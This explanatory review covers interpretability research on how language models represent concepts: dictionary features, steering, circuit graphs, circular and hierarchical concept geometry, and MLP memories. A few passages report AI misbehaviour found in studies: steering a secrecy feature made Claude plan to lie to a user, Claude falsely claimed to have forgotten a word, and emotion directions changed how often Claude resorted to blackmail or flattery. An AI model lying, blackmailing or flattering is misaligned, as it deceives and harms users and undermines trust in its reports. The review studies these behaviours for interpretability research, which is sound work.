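Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for directions without choosing the concepts in advance. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

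The best-known entry is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Nearly all the text that activates it most strongly mentions the bridge. It was also the most active entry, on average, for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. Photographs of the bridge activated it too. The autoencoder was trained only on text and could not have learned to link the words with the photographs, so Claude must already have represented both in a similar direction.

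Other entries respond to more abstract concepts. One activates on a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activates on division by zero and on function calls with invalid input. Another activates on functions that perform addition, including one that adds only by calling another function. An entry for hidden "backdoors" in software also responds to pictures of concealed cameras.

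To find out whether Claude uses these directions, Templeton and colleagues turned to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction v to its activations:

x ← x + αv

Here α sets the strength. Their version fixed one entry's activation at a chosen value, usually several times the highest value it had reached on ordinary text.

- With the Golden Gate Bridge entry at 10 times its maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.
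- With the code-error entry at 3 times its maximum, Claude predicted an error message for correct code. With a strongly negative value, it predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.
- With the addition entry at 5 times its maximum, Claude answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3.
- With an entry for secrecy at 5 times its maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.

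Steering could also make answers more honest. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it normally claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its input. Raising either an entry for internal conflict or one for openness and honesty made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it.

Templeton and colleagues based these interpretations only on the text that activates each entry, so the agreement between that text and the entry's effect is good evidence that the interpretations are right. However, the experiments used activations several times the normal maximum, which put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. The experiments therefore show what a direction can do to the output but reveal less about its usual role.

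Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had an entry in the dictionary. Whether a concept had an entry depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training data. A dictionary would probably need about a billion working entries to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

The entries were also mostly distinct from neurons. In the smallest dictionary, 82% of the sampled entries had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. By automatic scoring, randomly chosen entries were much easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Cammarata's later counts suggest that the tools of the time underrated neurons, but he studied other models.

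### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how such concepts work together in a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million entries, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. For a given prompt, they could then draw a graph of which active entries raised or lowered others and which affected the output. The graph doesn't explain the model's attention patterns because they are taken directly from the original model.

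The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised an association between the two cities or worked out the state first. In the graph, entries for Dallas activated entries for Texas, and entries for "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming entries made "Austin" more likely. Some influence also bypassed the Texas entries.

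The graph describes only the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas entries made Claude name other state capitals. Suppressing the entries for naming a capital made it give an answer that was not a capital. When they suppressed the Texas entries and activated the California entries, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

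A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. The later steps must have used whichever US state the model represented midway through the computation. Swapping in places that are not US states worked too, but some needed a stronger intervention. Arora and colleagues found the same step from city to state in small groups of neurons in Llama, so the finding doesn't depend on a learned dictionary.

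Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that a model can use an intermediate concept, but not how often it does.

### Concepts shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs contained language-specific entries, which tracked the language and determined the final word, and 27 shared entries for smallness, opposites and largeness. Of these 27, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs.

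The researchers could separately change the operation, the word it applied to, and the language of the answer. When they replaced the entries for opposites with entries for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the correct language each time. Replacing the entries for "small" with those for "hot" produced the word for "cold" in each language. Changing the language entries changed only the language of the answer. The synonym swap needed about six times the normal activation, so the parts are less interchangeable than these results suggest.

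To measure sharing more generally, they calculated the intersection over union of the entries that activated on a paragraph and on its translation, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Translations shared many more entries in the middle layers than in the first or last. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which use different scripts.

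English still has a special position. The shared entries for "large" connect more strongly to the English word than to its translations, which depend more on language-specific entries. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are multilingual, with English as the default output.

### From words to concepts to the next token

The task determines the order of the layers. A transformer receives pieces of words, so its early layers have to assemble them. In the French prompt, for instance, "contraire" spans several tokens, which the early layers combine before the shared entries for opposites activate. The last layers have to turn the result back into a token.

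Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, traced this change in newer Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream there would affect the stream at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix:

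J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the matrix that normally produces the output, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lens therefore has one direction per token in each layer. A high score means that, across many contexts, the activations would tend to make the model use that token at some point. Averaging across contexts removes effects that depend on a single prompt.

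For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer, 49. The lens's top result was 21 about 71% of the way through the model, 42 slightly later, and 49 only in the last layers. These are the results of the calculation's three steps, in order, but 21 and 42 never appeared in the output.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in many of the middle layers was "orange". In the final layers it was "edly", the next token. The researchers found a similar pattern across many prompts. The lens gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, abstract concepts from about 38% to 92% of its depth, and the next token after that.

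The noise in the early layers could come from the lens instead of the model, but a separate test that didn't use the lens made this less likely. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names and put the result in an ordinary sentence. In early layers, the activations moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions of the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, they stayed close to one country and switched sharply to the other at a threshold.

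### A workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions form a "global workspace". The term comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. They claim that many parts of the model can read and use a concept in this form, but not that Claude has subjective experience.

They tested this by swapping one concept for another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the part of the activations along the "spider" direction with an equal part along the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that each required one unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

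The same swap should also work for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Doubling the strength raised that to 101. Swaps failed most often for number words, which the lens had barely detected.

The study also gives reason to doubt that a concept has only one direction. The researchers made a vector for each concept by averaging activations from prompts such as "Tell me about spiders" and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split this vector into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When they asked Claude to think of an item from a category and name it, swapping the lens part for another item's brought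 that item into the top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size.

The remainder may matter for other tasks. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" along the lens directions. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language in some other form, which it uses for writing. Researchers who tested only one of these tasks could conclude that the directions control the language or that they have no effect, depending on the task.

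The lens only covers concepts named by a single token, and the researchers consider the picture it gives of the workspace incomplete. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports reproducing some of the findings in an open-weight model, in a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions with a simpler method. They chose 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. To find each emotion's direction, they averaged the residual stream over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which the residual stream varies on emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated properties.

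The resulting directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000 made little difference in the early layers. In later layers, it increased the activation along the "terrified" direction, although the user sounded happy in both versions. As with the translated paragraphs, the early layers mostly reflected the words themselves.

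The directions also affected Claude's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between activities, two at a time, from a set of 64, and turned the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The scores ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Adding the "blissful" direction while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the direction predicted Claude's preferences when no direction was added. In other tests, the directions affected how often Claude resorted to blackmail or flattery.

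Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that Claude feels anything. The directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or next phrase, regardless of who has it. The researchers also looked for a direction that tracks a character's emotion continuously, even when the character hides it. In test conversations, a probe with 15 possible answers identified the hidden emotion 76% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little emotional content, so the researchers suspected that it had learned peculiarities of the artificial conversations rather than a character's lasting emotional state.

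### What labels leave out

Researchers usually name a dictionary entry based on the texts that activate it most strongly. For four entries, including the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text fitted the name for about 1,000 activations each. Texts that activated an entry strongly fitted its name well, but those that activated it weakly fitted less well. At lower levels, the Golden Gate Bridge entry also responds to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks, so its name is too specific for its weaker activations.

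Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring the opposite error, an entry staying inactive when its concept is present, as happens with absorption. An entry named "deception" could also activate when nobody is lying, for example in a conversation about spies. They warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

Strong activation is also a poor guide to how much an entry affects the answer. For a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the entry for California was among the five with the largest effect but ranked 97th by activation. Only three of the ten most active entries were among the ten most influential.

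### Steering compared with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for detecting and steering concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer that kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge but ignored the instruction would score zero.

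Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, which adjusts the model's weights. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. For detecting concepts in text, the best methods included subtracting the average activations on text without the concept from the average on text with it, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions. Sparse autoencoders also did worse at detection.

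Templeton and colleagues had less success with subtracting activations. The resulting directions were hard to interpret and mostly ineffective for steering, probably because they used only the few examples that had helped them find each dictionary entry. An average over a handful of prompts is likely to include much that has nothing to do with the concept. *AxBench* supplied a larger training set for each concept, and with enough labelled examples, subtraction seems to work better than a dictionary. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for, as with the entry for internal conflict, which Templeton and colleagues had not expected to find.

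The comparison may also put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage. Its concepts came from automatic labels of dictionary entries, so a mislabeled entry would fail even if its direction had a consistent effect. The labels describe what activates an entry, while steering depends on how the entry affects the output. Prompting does not show how the model represents the concept. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders as a practical tool than against the linear representation hypothesis, since a difference between two averages is also a direction.

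## Concepts that take the form of circles, curves and hierarchies

A single direction works well for a concept that is present to some degree, such as deception, but badly for the days of the week. If the seven days lie along a line, Monday and Sunday are at opposite ends, although they are neighbours in the calendar. A circle keeps them next to each other, but it requires two dimensions. Researchers use the term "concept manifold" for a curve or surface along which a concept's values lie in order.

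*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional ones. A feature doesn't qualify if rotating the axes can make its two coordinates independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or if it splits into parts that are never active together, as when each dog breed has its own direction. A circle passes both tests. Its two coordinates constrain each other however the axes are rotated.

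### Days and months in a circle

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open language model. They expected an autoencoder to cover a circle with many entries that point in similar directions, so they grouped the entries by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result along the axes of greatest variation. In GPT-2, one group showed the seven days in calendar order around a circle. Others showed the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral had circles for days and months. When they automatically scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on the two tests, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They found few other groups with such a clear meaning, and could not tell whether multi-dimensional features are rare or their method had missed them.

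Researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving the models calendar arithmetic problems, such as "Two days from Monday is". The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Model | Days (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 can't do the sums even though it has the circles. Finding a circle in a model's activations therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it to calculate.

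In the other two models, Engels and colleagues located the circle in the activations at the token for the starting day or month, then moved the activation to the position of a different day or month. They set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's preference between the old and new answers almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation at that token. In Mistral, they also tried points all over the circle's plane, and the results implied that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

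### A sum as a rotation

A circle makes calendar arithmetic simple in principle. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day d at

p(d) = (cos(360° × d/7), sin(360° × d/7))

Adding three days means turning by φ = 3 × 360°/7, or about 154.3°:

x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ

If Monday is day 0, Friday is day 4 and lies at 205.7° on the circle, with coordinates of about (−0.90, −0.43). Adding three days rotates this point by φ = 154.3°, for which cos φ is about −0.90 and sin φ is about 0.43. The result is (1, 0), which is Monday. On a line, 4 + 3 = 7 would go past Sunday, which is day 6, and the model would need another step to subtract 7.

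Small transformers trained only on sums that wrap around, as months do after December, use circles to compute them. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses a different method. For "six months after August", it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The model adds the month and the number of months in layer 18, at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues found a circle of months at the token for "August", but at the last token they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. When they transplanted the relevant part of layer 18 from a month question into an ordinary addition, the model output the sum, such as 14 or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month. When they did the reverse, from "6+8=" into a month question, the model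 answered "February". The transplant also yielded the correct sum 63% of the time for questions the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October". Many of the model's mistakes therefore come from converting the sum into a month.

The addition does use circles, but they represent numbers and have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12. On the circle with period 10, August (8) is at 288° and six is at 216°. These add up to 504°, which is the same angle as 144°, the position of 4. This gives the last digit of 14, and the other circles narrow down the rest. Turning by a variable angle requires multiplication, and Llama's neurons, like Qwen's, multiply two readings of the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. In roughly 17 of them, one reading varies with the starting month, day or hour and the other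 with the amount to add. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

This is compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the token for the starting day, and a new starting day would change the answer whatever method the model used to add. Their experiment shows that later layers read the day from the circle, but not that the model adds by rotating it.

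### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle represents time continuously, a point between Monday and Tuesday should stand for a time such as Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea further in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

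They reproduced the shifts, but exact clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far. They then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation halfway to the next day along the circle, which changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large push outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. Llama therefore represents the time of day, but not on this circle.

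The gaps could instead represent uncertainty about the day. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre. Gupta and colleagues also looked at nearly 50,000 web page excerpts that end in the name of a day. The preceding text shifted all seven days together, and after they subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters with little in between.

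The effect of steering around the circle depended on the layer. In layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in the gaps. In layer 28, it changed smoothly, as in earlier studies that steered in late layers. Near the end of the model, a change in the activations affects the token scores almost directly, so a smooth response there is little evidence that the points in between have a meaning. Days are an unfavourable case for finding continuity because text names only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave colours and other continuous concepts for later work.

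### Counting characters to the end of a line

The number of characters in a line can take many more values. In text wrapped to a fixed width, a language model has to predict where each line ends. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the line already has 42, and the next word is "aluminum" with a full stop. The word, the full stop and the space before them take up ten characters, so the line has to break. The model's input is tokens instead of letters, so it must also learn how long each token is.

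*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line to decide when to break it. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so high probe accuracy alone doesn't show that a concept lies along a single direction. Ten dictionary entries covered the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, much as each of InceptionV1's curve detectors covers a range of orientations. Removing the six dimensions harmed Claude's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break, and substituting the average for a different count changed whether Claude broke the line.

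One reason for the curve is that 150 positions on a straight line would need either very large activations at one end or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep neighbours far enough apart to distinguish while all the activations stay about the same size.

Another reason is that the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. An attention head compares two vectors by taking their dot product. If count i and width k were numbers on a line, the product would be proportional to i × k, which simply grows with the count. Now suppose that each character corresponds to an angle θ on a circle, and that the head turns the count forward by ε characters before comparing. The product is then

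cos(θ(i + ε − k))

which is largest when i = k − ε. With a width of 50 and ε = 5, the head responds most at 45 characters. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate it in this way. One head alone would respond similarly with 5 and with 17 characters left. Several heads with different offsets together distinguish all the distances that matter.

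Near its end, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular dimensions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. A boundary calculated from average activations predicted real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1).

Many attention heads together produce the character count. In the first layer, each head roughly estimates the count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for longer or shorter tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line. The curve appears only when the model adds the outputs, so a researcher who studied the heads separately would see a collection of directions instead.

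### Training a model's shapes directly

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving these shapes improves a model's answers. They trained a small set of extra weights in Llama-3.1-8B to move its activations towards ideal positions, without training on the answers. For questions about months, these positions were evenly spaced points on the number circles for the starting month and the number of months to add. For line breaks, the positions lay on a helix. For comparison, they trained the model on the correct answers in the usual way.

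| | Original model | Trained on shapes | Trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month questions answered correctly | 36.3% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Average line-break error, in characters | 13.5 | 7.3 | 4.6 |

This is good evidence that researchers had identified shapes connected with the task. However, when Todd and colleagues copied the improved positions on the number circles into the original model, its accuracy on months rose only to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. The tidier circles alone therefore do not explain the better answers, and training on the shapes must also have changed something else that the model needs.

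### Shapes from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace shapes such as GPT-2's circles to the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January and February appear together about as often, relative to their overall frequency, as June and July. GPT-2 can't do calendar arithmetic, so usefulness for that task can't explain why its circles formed.

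They worked out the consequences for word2vec, a simple method that gives each word a vector based on which words occur near it. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies, the method approximates the table

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry in the table is positive if its two words occur together more often than chance would predict. The vectors come from the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that are only scaled when multiplied by the table.

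In a small example with invented numbers, M is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0.5 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the eigenvector with the largest scale is (1, 1, 1, 1), which doesn't distinguish the seasons. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with a scale of 1.5. Using these as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons lie in order around a circle, although M contains only similarities between pairs.

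Karkada and colleagues proved the general version. For evenly spaced words on a cycle, the coordinates are pairs of sines and cosines. With realistic statistics, the slowest waves are the largest, and the faster ones add ripples to the circle. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open curve with ripples, and the same reasoning explains why maps of places appear. Language models showed similar shapes, but this match is weaker evidence than the proof, which covers only word vectors and not how a transformer adapts a word to its context. For example, the arrangement of the months became more circular in later layers when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

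The vectors for the months still formed a circle after every co-occurrence between two months was removed from the statistics of English Wikipedia, as long as the vectors had far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had words. Many other words are seasonal, and how often they occur near each month is enough to put the months in order. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite.

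Claude's character count needs a different explanation, because no word stands for "42 characters into the line" and the attention heads have to calculate it. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced its ripples in a simulation without text. They placed 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere and made near neighbours attract each other and all other pairs repel, and the points settled into a rippled curve. Similar shapes can therefore arise either from patterns in the data or from fitting many ordered values into a few dimensions.

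### Animals, birds and fish

Other concepts form a tree. A bird is an animal, and an animal is an organism. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe how Park and colleagues extended the linear representation hypothesis to such trees. Steering from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal but not whether the text is about an animal. A more specific concept should therefore consist of the general one plus a component at right angles to it:

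bird = animal + b, where animal · b = 0

If the vector for "animal" is (1, 0, 0), the vectors for "bird" and "fish" could be (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Both have a dot product of 1 with "animal", so a probe for animals responds equally to each. The vector from "bird" to "fish" is (0, −1, 1), which has a dot product of 0 with "animal".

Adding "mammal" in the same way takes a fourth dimension. The three kinds of animal are then equally far from one another and form the corners of an equilateral triangle. Four kinds form a tetrahedron, and shapes of this type are called simplices. A simplex suits categories that have no natural order, because each is equally far from all the others. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the categories in image classifiers converge on the corners of a simplex in the last layer, and later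 work that found a similar structure in language models.

Nava and Wyart asked whether word statistics could produce such a hierarchy. Using WordNet, a database that links English nouns to more general ones, they confirmed that words closer together in its tree occur together more often. They then proved that, for a symmetrical tree, the main axes of variation in the word vectors should separate large branches first and smaller ones later. In a tree of organisms, the second axis separated animals from plants, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same pattern in word2vec vectors for many parts of WordNet and in the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B.

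The right angles follow only in part. Nava and Wyart fitted the decline in co-occurrence with

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of steps between two words in the tree. In the idealised theory, f(d) is also the dot product of their vectors. Both "bird" and "fish" are one step from "animal", so each has a product of 0.57 with it, and the difference between them is at right angles to "animal", as Park and colleagues expect. But "bird" minus "animal" has a product of about −1.4 with "animal" instead of 0. Word vectors are not the same as the concept directions that Park and colleagues describe, so this doesn't refute their account. It does show that ordinary word statistics can produce some of the expected right angles without any special mechanism for hierarchies. Finding those angles in a model is therefore weak evidence that it uses them to keep general and specific concepts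 apart.

### Dictionaries that break up a curve

Sparse autoencoders are designed to find separate directions, so curves are difficult for them. A circle around the origin lies in a two-dimensional plane, but an ordinary autoencoder needs at least three directions to reach every point on it because its activations can't be negative. Ideally, a small, fixed group of directions would cover the entire curve.

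Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five kinds of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, using concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. None captured a concept's shape in a compact group of entries. Reconstruction kept improving as they added entries, well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. For years, some entries activated every ten years, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, because the shape is spread across many overlapping entries. The dictionary as a whole preserves the curve, but it is not recognisable from any single entry.

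This could partly explain why dictionaries trained on the same activations disagree. Two runs may divide the same curve at different points. It could also explain why steering with one entry often works badly, since pushing activations along a straight line soon moves them off the curve.

To recover a shape, a researcher has to work out which entries belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped entries that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared grouping methods on days, colours and temperatures, and found this one unreliable because entries for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Grouping entries by whether they activate together or exclude one another worked better. This method also revealed a shape they had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They still consider such grouping a workaround,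 because entries that respond to several concepts blur the pattern.

### Blocks of directions in image models

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the dictionary instead. Each entry in their block-sparse featurizers is a small group of directions, called a block, in place of a single one. The reconstruction is

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … 

where D₁ contains the directions of the first block and z₁ is a short list of coordinates, which can be negative. In two of the three versions, only the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors stay active. The length of z₁ measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which variety of the concept it is. In artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and other known shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a Top-K sparse autoencoder.

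Blocks also shorten descriptions. Identifying which of 1,000 blocks is active takes about 10 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the same three among 3,000 separate directions takes about 32 bits. Recording the block's coordinates takes more bits, and a larger block has more coordinates, so the ideal size is a compromise. For the image model DINOv3, the best size was two to four directions. When Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 directions per block, the average block still used only about three. This estimate depends on the method's assumption that concepts occupy small flat subspaces, and it doesn't show that DINOv3 uses each block as a unit.

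InceptionV1's curve detectors provided a case with a known answer. A single block covered all the curve orientations, whereas each neuron or entry in Gorton's dictionary covers only some of them. As a drawn curve turned through a full circle, a wave that completed one cycle accounted for 59% of the variation in the block's output. A wave with two cycles, which has the same value when the curve is rotated by 180°, accounted for another 18%, and a wave with three cycles accounted for 12%. The two-cycle wave could explain why some of the curve neurons that Olah and colleagues studied respond at two opposite orientations.

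The individual neurons are still real, since later layers of InceptionV1 receive input from each of them through separate weights. The block describes what the neurons represent together. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about Claude's character count, which can be described as either ten features or one curve.

In DINOv3, some blocks correspond to properties that belong to no particular object. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun around them, and the strength of one block varied with the brightness of the scene. Another block ranged from cabbages to cauliflowers, and images generated for points in between changed gradually from leaves to florets. This gradual change suggests a continuum, but Gupta and colleagues' results for weekdays are a reason to check whether real photographs also fall between the two ends.

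### Do the shapes differ between images and text?

The best-studied shapes appear in both kinds of network. InceptionV1 has a circle for the orientation of curves, and language models have circles for days and months. In both cases, the lowest-frequency wave is the largest and higher-frequency waves add detail. Both kinds of network also arrange categories as simplexes. The concepts they represent with these shapes differ much more, with orientation, brightness and the parts of a face in image models, and dates, character counts and degrees of uncertainty in language models.

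The weekdays have gaps between them, while a curve in a photograph can have any orientation. This difference probably reflects the concepts more than the type of network, because Claude, a language model, represents character count with closely spaced values along its whole length. The shapes may also arise similarly in both types of network. Photographs contain curves at many angles, and this regularity could produce a circle in the same way that the regular spacing of months does in text, although Karkada and colleagues tested only text.

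How common such shapes are is less clear. For language models, researchers have mostly chosen concepts with an obvious order, such as dates and numbers, which are the most likely to form curves. The estimate of about three dimensions per concept covers a broad sample of blocks, but only from DINOv3. Training the same block-sparse featurizers on a language model and measuring how many dimensions the blocks use would allow a fairer comparison.

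## How language models store facts about a concept in their weights

Recognising a concept is different from knowing facts about it. To recognise the Space Needle, a language model has to combine the tokens of its name into a representation of one particular tower. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", it also has to link that tower with Seattle. The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the link has to come from the weights. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes learning a fact as learning a connection between features, and places these connections mainly in the MLP layers. The step from Dallas to Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one such connection.

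### MLP layers as key-value memories

A key-value memory is a collection of pairs. When an input matches a key, the memory returns the value that goes with it. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argue that MLP layers work in much this way. A neuron's row of W₁ is its key, kᵢ, and its column of W₂ is its value, vᵢ. Without the biases, the layer computes

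MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

Many keys can match the residual stream x at once, and the layer adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches.

To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the first nine layers, most patterns concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". Patterns based on meaning, such as text about television shows, were more common in later layers.

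They then checked which token each value favoured. In the last six layers, this token matched the one that followed the neuron's top example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for guessing. In the earlier layers, the two almost never matched. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer as a whole favoured a token that none of its neurons favoured individually. So the neurons pair patterns with responses, but a layer's output usually combines the responses of hundreds of neurons. Patterns such as "text about television shows" are also not facts about a particular thing.

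### The steps of recall

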